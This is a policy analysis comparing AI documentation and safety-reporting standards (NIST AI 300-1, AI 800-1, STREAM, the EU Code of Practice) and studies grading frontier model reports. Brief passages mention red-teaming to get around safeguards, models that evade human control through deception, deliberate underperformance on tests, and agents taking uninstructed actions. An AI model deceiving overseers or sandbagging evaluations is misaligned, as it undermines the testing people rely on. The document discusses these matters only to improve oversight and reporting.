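Eighteen civil rights and civil society organizations argued for this in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), sent on March 31 about the draft known as AI 800-2. They write that government agencies already use AI models in housing, health care, courts and benefits, often without adequate testing. They also argue that developers tend to optimize for whatever an evaluation framework measures. If the framework ignores discrimination, developers have less reason to reduce it.

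The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the first signatory, had tried NIST's draft on a practical case. It asked several language models to recommend houses to potential buyers and looked for racial bias and steering (directing buyers of different races to different areas). NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. Its staff also read the raw answers and found errors that automated scoring had missed.

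An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a model gives suitable recommendations to 760 of 800 white buyers and 140 of 200 Black buyers. Its overall success rate is 90%, but the rate is 95% for white buyers and 70% for Black buyers. The letter asks for results broken down by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. It also asks for tests of whether a model treats people differently when only one of these characteristics changes, and for mandatory assessment of discriminatory outputs wherever civil rights law applies.

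The coalition wants the text to include instructions for testing for discrimination in housing, lending or employment, so a longer list of harms that mentioned discrimination would not satisfy its requests. Meeting them would take something closer to a version of STREAM written for areas such as housing.

McCaslin and colleagues chose their narrow subject for practical reasons. Benchmarks are common in safety reports and need different reporting rules from other tests. Security agencies have long studied chemical and biological misuse, and there seems to be more agreement about which capabilities would be dangerous in this field than in many others. Because the type of threat is known, a criterion can cover who might misuse a model and with what agent, which would make little sense for copyright.

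The severity of the harms is another reason to start there. Regulators can at least detect the damage from a biased housing tool and partly compensate for it, whereas a successful biological attack could kill many people before anyone traced it to a model. This justifies extra detail on weapons, but it doesn't justify leaving out other risks. A developer could earn full marks under STREAM with a report that never mentions cyberattacks, and readers couldn't tell from the score that they were missing.

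Using several narrow texts together would solve part of this problem. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to extend fairly easily to AI self-improvement and cybersecurity. But someone would still have to decide which texts a given model needs, and the set could cover only harms that its writers had thought of.

### Safeguards outside the model

The texts also differ in how they define what is being documented. Amironesei and Dunietz define an AI model as only its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They exclude components that process the model's output, such as guardrail classifiers, which check what a model writes and can block harmful answers.

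This definition oddly separates safeguards trained into a model from those added around it. When a model refuses a request because of its training, the refusal comes from its parameters, and the default profile mentions refusal training as something a developer may describe. But a classifier that blocks an answer to the same request is outside the model.

The split matters most when the developer's safety claim depends on the classifier. Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous virus. The model refuses 600 and answers 400. The classifier blocks 380 of those answers, so 20 reach users. The developer can say only 2% of harmful requests succeed, but without the classifier the figure would be 40%.

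Now suppose that biologists complain about blocked homework questions, and the developer makes the classifier less strict. It now blocks 320 of the 400 harmful answers, so 80 get through, four times as many as before. The model's name, version and parameters haven't changed, so a document that conformed to AI 300-1 before the change still conforms. It would also still conform if the developer offered the model to some customers without the classifier.

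The developer could describe the classifier in the field for risk analyses, which may include measures taken against a risk, or add a top-level field for it. Since the classifier is normally an AI model too, it could also have its own document. But the developer is not asked in any field how well the chatbot and the classifier work together, and the 2% figure depends on that.

The table compares what three texts ask about safeguards.

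| Subject | NIST AI 300-1, default profile | STREAM | NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Optional, under Training | Whether it was active during the test | Describe publicly |
| Output classifier | Outside the definition of a model | Whether it was active during the test | Describe publicly, including how it applies to each way of getting the model |
| Resistance to attack | Optional, for the model alone | How hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards, for full credit | Test it with a red team and record a summary of the results |

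STREAM covers safeguards mainly to help readers interpret benchmark scores. A developer that admits its model is dangerous and relies on a classifier would need to test the classifier itself, and STREAM's first version has no criteria for such tests.

AI 800-1 is the most useful of the three here, even though it comes from a standards body and is the oldest. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. For each red-team exercise, it suggests recording the testers' expertise, resources, access and time, and how far they got. It also suggests that public reports describe the safeguards in as much detail as possible without making them ineffective. For the chatbot, that would probably mean publishing the 40% and the 2% but keeping the wording of successful attacks private. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST presents the practices as examples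 that may not suit every developer.

### Why NIST left out whole systems

Amironesei and Dunietz give two reasons for covering only the model. First, they consider practices for documenting whole systems less mature, with a "dearth of literature" for a standard to build on. Second, NIST could not find a principled way to include some system components and exclude others, so adding classifiers might commit it to documenting entire products. They invite reviewers of the draft to suggest a way to choose.

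The Center for Democracy & Technology objected to this limit when NIST proposed it in its 2025 outline. According to CADE's summary, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the center argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and it had found "multiple research frameworks" for documenting systems. It asked only that NIST acknowledge that such documentation is important and say that future work would focus on it. The July 2026 draft leaves the subject to future work but gives no plan or date.

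Both sides could be right about the literature, since it can offer several competing frameworks without a settled practice that national standards bodies could agree to adopt. Still, NIST's reason is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because frontier developers already publish system cards and SC 42 has published guidance on assessing the impact of whole systems, in ISO/IEC 42005.

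NIST's second difficulty also seems easier to solve for a safety report. A profile for frontier models could require a developer to describe every component that its safety claim depends on. For the chatbot, the description would cover the classifier, its current setting and which customers get the model without the classifier, but not the billing software. A general template can't easily use this rule, because many of the documents it covers make no safety claim. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge in a footnote that much of their template would work for a wider set of components, with some adaptation.

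### Models used only inside the company

An unreleased model can still cause harm. Someone can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, or an agent can do something nobody asked for, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

NIST AI 300-1 applies to public documents about a model whether or not the model is public. A developer could therefore use the template for an internal model, though the default profile recommends a contact point, a version number and a release date only if outsiders have access to the model. STREAM is meant for reports published alongside a deployment, and none of its criteria covers how the developer's own staff use the model.

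The draft of AI 800-1 advises developers to list the likely threats before training starts, test the model during training, and protect the weights from thieves and insiders. For the most severe risks, it suggests restricting and monitoring access even for the people who build and test the model. But it covers only deliberate misuse by people. Its definition of a dual-use model includes one that can evade human control through deception, yet it has no practices for a model that does so without a person directing it to.

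Newer government guidance addresses some of this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, gives voluntary advice on agents that take significant uninstructed actions, including during training or evaluation. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop where more than 400 participants discussed malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse.

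Among the researchers, those who write about safety cases, such as Buhl and Korbak and their colleagues, have paid the most attention to internal models. Their papers are not reporting checklists, so a developer would have to combine them with something like STREAM to publish a safety report on an internal model. Readers are less likely to notice if a developer publishes no report on such a model, because they may not know it exists.

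## What published reports contain when checked

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM standard to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, and STREAM came out in August, so the grades show how much the companies disclosed before the standard existed.

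### How Reed and colleagues graded the reports

Reed and colleagues used STREAM's scoring rules to rate each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For most tests, two of the three authors made their ratings independently and recorded their reasons. Only one did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. All three then reviewed the ratings together and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent each company's safety team the ratings and reasons for its own report, invited objections, and considered these before deciding the final grades themselves.

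All three graders are among STREAM's eight authors. They presumably knew what each criterion meant, but were also more likely than most people to think the criteria matter. They acknowledge that reasonable graders could disagree with some of their ratings, or with the criteria themselves.

The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model or had written too little about these tests for a useful comparison, so the industry as a whole would probably have done worse.

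### What the three reports left out

Even these reports had large gaps. Counting criteria met only in part, the o3 and Claude 4 reports met about half of the applicable criteria for their best-documented tests, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met about a quarter.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 | 20 |
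| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-documented test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented tests | 5 | 19 |

Reed and colleagues also looked for the best disclosure on each criterion in any of the reports. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave enough detail about some test to earn credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. A developer that copied the best example for every criterion would get eight full points and eight half points, or 12 out of 23. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient only if it earns every point, so the best practices of spring 2025 combined would earn about half the points required.

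The reports had different strengths:

| Group of criteria | Better examples | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests | No report had a sample question |
| Design and grading | OpenAI explained how it had changed ProtocolQA | OpenAI did not explain what its easier format meant for a virology test |
| Elicitation | Some basic information | No report had full details |
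| Performance | Google gave labeled confidence intervals for the virology test | OpenAI and Anthropic did not |
| Baseline | OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test | Google compared its model only with earlier Gemini models |
| Interpretation | OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally | No report stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion |

Some of these gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which looks like no progress. But OpenAI had used a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to show the difference. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio had not yet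 published its recommended format when the o3 report came out.

Readers of Google's report could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessors, but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in the harder format. Still, most of the missing numbers were already public, and Google could have added them in a few lines.

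Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, which OpenAI had done in 2024. (A test this small also has a wide margin of error, up to 17 percentage points either way if the questions are independent.)

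A study like this needs a specific text to grade reports against. All three reports name their models, which is the only thing the NIST base template requires, so a grader using that template would have found almost nothing missing.

### Newer safety reports

The grades describe reporting in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed and recommended grading newer ones. Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 report.

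Other assessments are looser. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, catalogs what system cards contain. One entry on cybersecurity tests lists the model's tools, the baselines and the metrics, all details that STREAM would call for. In July, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with strong external testing. These are judgments about companies' practices, so they can't show whether the gaps of 2025 have closed. Reporting on other risks still looks thin. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that frontier developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as fairness and privacy.

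### Missing settings in 100,000 results

Poor documentation is also common outside safety reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most of the results came from leaderboards, testing software and volunteer contributions.

To decide what information should be reported with a result, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run evaluations or use them to make decisions. Their software gathers the results, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and records which fields are blank.

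Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric for the minimum information someone would need to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, this is only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens it can generate. For a test of an AI agent, it also includes the software that runs the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

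| Detail | Share of combinations without it |
|---|---|
| Maximum tokens | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan and limits (agents only) | 100% |
| At least one of the required settings | 96.5% |

Much of their data comes from a larger database, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. Batzner and colleagues found both temperature and maximum tokens filled in 23% of the time. That looks much better, but it is an average that weights 31 reporting formats equally, so a small, careful source counts as much as a huge, careless one. Averaged the same way, 30% of records include the number of samples behind a result's uncertainty. This only indirectly measures how often results come with a confidence interval, since a source can give the number of samples without one.

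Missing test settings can hide large differences. Batzner and colleagues cite an older model, LLaMA 65B, which had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test because the testers used different software. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's scores on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

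A database field may be blank because the software did not read the paper or appendix that contains the detail, so a blank doesn't prove that the developer withheld it. This could help explain a gap found in 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' had 0.0%. Developers may well disclose less, but a rate of exactly zero suggests that the database also collects their results from places that don't list settings.

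The finding on benchmark documentation calls for even more caution. Reuel and colleagues scored each benchmark on 28 fields and found a median completeness of 10.7%. Much of this information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description in the system.

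The figures on settings are still a useful sign of normal practice in the field, but they cover only a small part of what readers of a safety report need to know about elicitation. A record could include both temperature and maximum tokens without mentioning jailbreaks, fine-tuning or refusals.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index grades companies rather than individual test results. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from their training data to how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle.

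The Index covers the same three models as Reed and colleagues' study, and its findings on testing are similar. Companies usually disclose that they tested for capabilities and risks, but often give too little detail for outsiders to understand or repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorized the answers. The two studies are somewhat less independent than they look, since Rishi Bommasani is an author of both the Index and STREAM.

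The 17-point fall probably exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others harder to meet. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

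In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own submissions, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. A company may therefore lose points for not taking part, even if its safety reports are as good as its competitors'.

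Only about nine of the 100 indicators concern how a company tests its models or safeguards, so a company could fail all of them and still score about 91. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a safety report, though it may reflect a company's general attitude to disclosure.

### What open questions produced in the Hiroshima Process

Reports submitted under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process are an example of what companies write when asked general questions. The voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, has 39 open questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organization identifies risks and manages security. One aim was to let readers compare organizations.

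*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 submissions, a survey of 110 people and interviews with others. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Amazon's was 23 pages, and one from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, was 10. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and a similar share answered some questions by referring to their other answers. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Eight organizations wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as companies that deploy AI.

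The companies had told the OECD that they were unsure which of these approaches to take, and the questions allowed any of them. A developer asked how it evaluates risk could give the score from a virology test, describe its ethics committee or link to its safety policy, and each would count as an answer.

Some of the variety came from the participants, which included telecommunications operators, cloud providers and data services as well as developers of large models. Some questions did not apply to all of them. The framework's designers also wanted an overview of each institution more than model-by-model test results. Bogen and colleagues found that flexible questions let very different organizations take part, and that some benefited internally from writing the report. But they also found that the flexibility made submissions hard to compare, and comparability was supposed to be one of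 the main benefits.

Not all participants wanted more comparison. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the organizations and heard objections to a proposed system for ranking or scoring the reports, according to a summary by Bogen and colleagues. A company that opposes scoring has an obvious reason to prefer open questions.

According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round eventually produced 25 reports. The OECD has since released Version 2.0, which is meant to attract a wider range of organizations, and will use reports submitted by September 1, 2026 in its next analysis. That will provide more material, but reports from a more varied group may be even harder to compare.

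### Disclosure and the quality of testing

STREAM scores and the other counts of missing details measure how much developers disclose, not how good their tests are. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as evidence of sound testing, so they don't issue grades or pass marks. To judge the testing, reviewers need more access, such as what METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's internal risk report.

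Omissions still limit what anyone can conclude from a score, but how much each one matters depends on the test. The missing human baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro left readers unable to interpret the results, while an unreported temperature setting might have little effect on a score. STREAM gives both kinds of omission similar weight, so two reports with the same total can differ a lot in how useful they are.

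### Whether developers have adopted the texts

No frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to using STREAM or the template in NIST AI 300-1. This is unsurprising for the NIST template, which came out as a draft only in July 2026 and could still change. STREAM has been available for over a year. Developers may follow parts of it without saying so, and the three companies that Reed and colleagues contacted at least know how they scored. But a more detailed report in 2026 would not prove that STREAM had influenced it, because the developer could also have been responding to new laws, criticism or the growing risks from its models.

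The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that detailed criteria can change what companies publish. In 2024, its researchers kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to submit reports, and spent months discussing these with staff. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some set up internal processes to produce it. Precise questions probably helped, because companies could see exactly what was missing. The direct contact and the prospect of a public ranking may also have helped, and the set of companies changed between the two years.

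Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies. This may be because signing made them more open or because more open companies were more willing to sign.

### How to test the effect of a standard

STREAM's narrow scope would allow a better test. If a developer adopted it, graders could compare the chemical and biological part of its reports before and after, using the cybersecurity part, which STREAM doesn't cover, as a control. Suppose the share of useful details rose from 40% to 70% in the chemical and biological part and from 40% to 55% in the cybersecurity part. The 15-point rise in the cybersecurity part would indicate how much reports were improving anyway, so the estimated effect of STREAM would be the other 15 points. This estimate could be too low if staff also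 applied STREAM's criteria to cybersecurity. The study would need several developers, preferably adopting the standard at different times, so that one company's reorganization or one new law could not explain the result.

A randomized trial could compare the two kinds of text directly. Developers would randomly assign each of their tests to be written up with STREAM, with NIST's default profile or in their usual way. Different people would have to write each set, because someone who had just used STREAM would probably remember its questions.

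The organizers could give the write-ups to outside experts who don't know which text the developer used. The experts would try to repeat each test and find flaws that the organizers already knew about. If they succeeded more often with the STREAM versions, that would be evidence that the extra detail is useful to readers. The outcome should not be a STREAM score, since a report written from a checklist will do well on that checklist.

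## What drafting records show about how text becomes general

The base template in NIST AI 300-1 requires a developer only to identify its model. Ten months before that draft came out, NIST recommended that developers fill in every field. Both versions are public, so anyone can see what changed, but neither records who asked for each change.

### From the outline to the July draft

In its September 2025 outline, NIST proposed a model template with the same eight top-level fields as the later draft. It used a single sentence to say that developers "should" provide every field, which made all eight recommended rather than required. NIST presented this as provisional and offered "should consider" as a softer option.

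In the July 2026 draft, the field that identifies the model became required, governance stayed recommended, and the other six fields, including evaluation, became optional. The table tracks some of the contents that matter most to a safety report. "Example" means the item appeared in an illustrative appendix with no formal force.

| Item | Outline, main template | Outline, appendix | July base template | July default profile |
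|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Recommended | Example | Required | Required |
| How the developer evaluated the model | Recommended | Example, in part | Optional | Recommended |
| Analysis of risks and impacts | Recommended | Example | Optional | Recommended if the public already knows of harm from this model or a similar one, otherwise optional |
| Confidence intervals | Not mentioned | Example | Not mentioned | Optional |
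| Evaluation by third parties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Optional |

The base template became less demanding, most of all about risk analysis. NIST recommended this analysis to everyone in the outline but now recommends it only after someone has documented harm.

But the document as a whole became more detailed. The outline's appendix had seven entries under evaluation, and the July profile has twelve. The profile has more force than the appendix it replaced, because a developer can claim conformity to it. The July draft also contains NIST's first real "shall" rules for the template, such as the rule that information matching a field must go in that field. NIST made the text general by moving detail into an optional profile rather than deleting it.

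Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates general to "maximize flexibility" across all contexts. They could be more prescriptive in the default profile because an organization that finds it unsuitable can choose or write another.

NIST had given a slightly different reason in the outline. It limited the templates to fields "whose inclusion has broad consensus" and left most of the detailed guidance to future work. It suggested that a second standard could supply the detail, as ISO/IEC 27002 does for ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard on managing information security. NIST was already selecting for agreement before it had any comments on the outline and before a standards committee had begun the formal search for agreement.

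### What the US Chamber of Commerce asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its comment on the outline in October 2025. Richards (2025), then an executive director at the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center, praised the model template as flexible and said it struck the right balance. He still asked NIST to use less prescriptive language and to leave out three items the Chamber considered sensitive or ambiguous: the types of algorithms used, the model's size in parameters, and hyperparameters (training settings that a developer chooses, such as how fast the model learns).

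The details don't clearly show that the Chamber got its way, even though six of the eight fields became optional.

Hyperparameters are the best match. In the outline, NIST recommended describing them, and in the July draft it only permits this. NIST removed algorithm types from the base template, but it also removed nearly all the lists of examples there, and algorithm types are still optional content in the default profile. The model's size was never in the outline's main template, only in the appendix, which the Chamber had declined to comment on until NIST clarified other points. In the July profile, developers may still include size in their description of the model.

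The two items in the main template belonged to the design and training fields, both of which became optional. That is weak evidence of influence, because so many fields became optional. If NIST had chosen the six optional fields at random, it would have picked both of these 54% of the time.

Two smaller changes fit the Chamber's comment more closely. Richards complained that a text about public reporting emphasized documentation "artifacts", a word he associated with audits. In the July draft, NIST defines the term and asks reviewers whether a clearer one exists. Richards also warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licenses and contracts or expose companies to lawsuits. Under the July profile, developers may relax the requirements for describing datasets where they can't reveal the information. Both changes address particular complaints and wouldn't have come from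 a general loosening of the template, though other commenters may have made the same points.

Some of the pressure was for more specific text. NIST reported in the outline that stakeholders wanted specificity about what to document, and in the July draft that they wanted concrete examples. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked NIST to commit to future work on whole systems, but NIST gave no plan or date. NIST acknowledged in July that it had heard "most notably from industry" that a standard would save time and effort. That comment was about the value of having a standard, not how general it should be, and a precise one might save more.

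A better test of the Chamber's influence is possible because NIST treats submissions on AI 300-1 as part of the public record. Someone could collect all the submissions, list each request with the organizations that made it, and check which requests NIST granted. Requests made by only one organization would be the most informative. If NIST granted such requests from industry far more often than those from civil society groups, that would be evidence of unequal influence, which a single comment letter and two drafts can't provide.

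### The guides that NIST writes for itself

NIST expects to lose control of AI 300-1 once the text enters the ISO/IEC process. In the outline, NIST expected to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor. By July it planned to "contribute heavily", though still as one participant among many.

AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, has a shorter drafting process. NIST wrote the draft, asked for public comments and will decide the final wording itself, without needing an outside committee to accept it.

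NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a guide of the same kind on November 24, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The guide is an initial public draft, so there are no revisions to trace yet. Its subject is narrower than that of AI 800-2 but harder in another way. Evaluators have to compare people's performance against what NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, calls a "status quo", such as using the internet.

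Suppose 110 volunteers with no laboratory training try to plan a virology experiment, half with access to a new model and half with only a search engine. In the first group, 45% produce a workable plan, compared with 30% in the second, an uplift of 15 percentage points. With 55 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33 points. A reader who sees only "15 points" can't know that the study is compatible with a large effect or none.

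What the comparison group can use matters as much as the size of the groups. If the second group could also use last year's chatbot, it might reach 40%, and the uplift would fall to 5 points. Both figures are valid, but the first estimates the effect of AI in general, and the second estimates the effect of releasing one more model. A report has to state what the comparison group was allowed to use so that readers can tell which effect the study estimated.

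These problems are common. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Nine of the studies were public, and the researchers didn't expect to publish three of the others, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. Published studies also often leave out important details of their methods.

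The experts described difficulties that ordinary trials rarely have. A company may update a model halfway through, so that early and late participants use different products. People in the comparison group may use AI tools anyway. Participants differ in how well they use a chatbot, and the public's skill keeps changing, so a result can go out of date even if the model is still current. The proposed remedies included frozen versions of models, shared libraries of tasks, and common conventions for comparison groups.

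Experts are still asking for common conventions, and this affects NIST and standards committees differently. NIST can publish preliminary advice on an unsettled subject and revise it later. A standards committee using the same evidence would have to reach general agreement on points where specialists don't yet agree, settle for a Technical Specification, or leave those points out.

### The EU's code of practice

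The European Commission used a third procedure for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the text. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the text but never voted on it. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out on July 10, 2025. Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them more access than most participants had.

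The first draft called for a safety and security report on each of the most capable models. The final text keeps the report and requires the developer to send it to the Commission's AI Office. Three parts of the final text directly affect what the report must contain.

The developer must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. The second requirement resembles the question in STREAM about which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

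The elicitation provision requires developers to use state-of-the-art testing methods to avoid underestimating a model, and at least to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The text mentions scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and computing budgets as ways to meet these requirements.

As evidence, the developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. For the invented virology test, the developer would include at least five of the model's answers. Random selection makes it harder to show only the reassuring ones.

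The final text also lacks other details from earlier drafts. Many provisions in the second draft had key performance indicators, which measured whether a developer was keeping its commitments. The final text has none. The number of commitments on safety and security fell from 16 in the March draft to 10 in the final text, partly because the chairs merged some. The first draft named six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination. The final text names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Developers still have to look for other risks, but discrimination is no longer one that every developer must assess.

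The text therefore lost some standards of comparison and covers less, but it kept its core reporting requirements. It is also less precise than STREAM in places. Two experts could disagree about whether a developer's elicitation was "state of the art", but they would normally agree about whether a report gave the number of test questions. The full report goes to a regulator, and the public gets a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

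Like NIST's drafts, the published versions of the Code show what changed but not who caused the changes. The one strong option for companies that objected was to refuse to sign. Meta refused, and the chairs did not change the text. The prospect of refusals may still have influenced the chairs earlier, since a code that no major developer signed would have achieved little.

### Who decides the wording, and how much it has to cover

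The Code went through comments from a thousand people and still contains specific duties, so consultation by itself doesn't make wording general. Participants could argue against the elicitation provision, but the chairs didn't need their agreement.

NIST's texts differ in both who controls the wording and how broadly they apply, so we can't conclude that control explains why one says more about testing than the other. AI 300-1 is heading for a consensus vote and requires almost nothing about testing, while NIST controls AI 800-2, which goes into statistics and transcripts. But AI 800-2 is for technical staff who run automated benchmarks on language models, and AI 300-1 is for any organization with any AI model. Advice to run each question several times makes sense for a chatbot whose answers vary, but it is pointless for a program that always gives the same photograph the same label.

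Setting more texts side by side helps to separate the two explanations.

| Text | Who decides the wording | Breadth | Detail about tests or arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | NIST | Broad: twelve risks of generative AI | Little on what to publish about each risk |
| NIST AI 300-1, base template | NIST so far | Very broad: any AI model | Very little |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST | Narrow: automated benchmarks of language models | A lot |
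| ISO/IEC 42001 | National bodies | Very broad: any organization that uses AI | Little |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | National bodies, with a partner organization | Narrow in content: the structure of an assurance case | A lot on form, nothing on quality |
| EU Code, safety and security | Independent chairs | Fairly narrow: severe risks from the most capable models | A lot |
| STREAM | Its authors | Very narrow: chemical and biological benchmarks | The most |

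The breadth of a text's subject fits the pattern in this table better than control over the text does. NIST had the final say over AI 600-1 and still wrote a general text, which covers a long list of risks. National bodies vote on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, yet it has definite requirements for one kind of argument. The seven texts were chosen for relevance, not at random, and "a lot" and "little" are judgments.

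NIST loosened the fields in AI 300-1 while it had full control of the text, and nobody outside NIST has voted on any of it. The consensus process could therefore have affected the text only through NIST's expectations about what the committees would accept. The outline's filter for "broad consensus" suggests that such expectations mattered. Amironesei and Dunietz point to the range of organizations the text has to suit. Both explanations can be true, because a text that has to suit every organization will also face more kinds of objectors when it goes to a vote.

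The documents also differ in what happens when an organization can't meet a precise requirement. In AI 300-1, a "shall" would bar any organization that couldn't comply from claiming conformity, whatever its size or field. Readers of AI 800-2 may ignore a demanding practice, which lets NIST be specific but also gives the guide little force. The Code fits this pattern less well because it is specific and its signatories have promised to follow it, but its demands on the most capable models apply to only a handful of companies.

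Breadth of subject and control over the text are hard to separate, partly because a drafter's goal often determines both. A research team that wants to write precise criteria will pick a narrow subject and keep the final say, while an agency that wants an international standard for everyone will pick a broad subject and give up the final say. The Code adds to the difficulty because it isn't entirely separate from the researcher proposals. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote STREAM, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency.

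AI 300-1 could soon provide a cleaner comparison. If SC 42 takes it on, the subject and intended readers will stay much the same while control passes from NIST to the national bodies. Anyone could then compare NIST's last version with the published standard, field by field. If required and recommended fields became optional, consensus would be the likely cause. If they stayed as they were, or the national bodies added requirements, breadth would seem the better explanation. The votes and comment periods alone take most of a year, so this comparison is unlikely to be possible before late 2027.

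## What models and studies of standards committees explain

Economists have studied standards committees since the 1980s. Most of their work is about compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together. It explains fairly well why committees are slow, but it is less clear how far it explains why they use general wording.

### Why agreement might favor general wording

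A determined objector can hold up a clause. The ISO/IEC rules require a committee's leaders to try to resolve sustained opposition, although it is not a veto. Softening the wording is often the easiest way to do this. If a member objects to "the developer shall report the token limit", changing "shall" to "should" may end the argument quickly. Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, writes that someone who takes part in bad faith can be "catastrophically disruptive" to consensus.

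Committee members also have different interests, and some have secrets to protect. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes companies that want standards for the components around their own technology but not for the areas where they have a technical lead. An AI developer with unusually good elicitation methods has a similar reason to resist a clause that would require it to disclose them, and one with poor methods may resist the clause to avoid embarrassment.

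A document written for every sector can require only what makes sense in all of them. An author working alone would face the same limit, so voting does not cause it.

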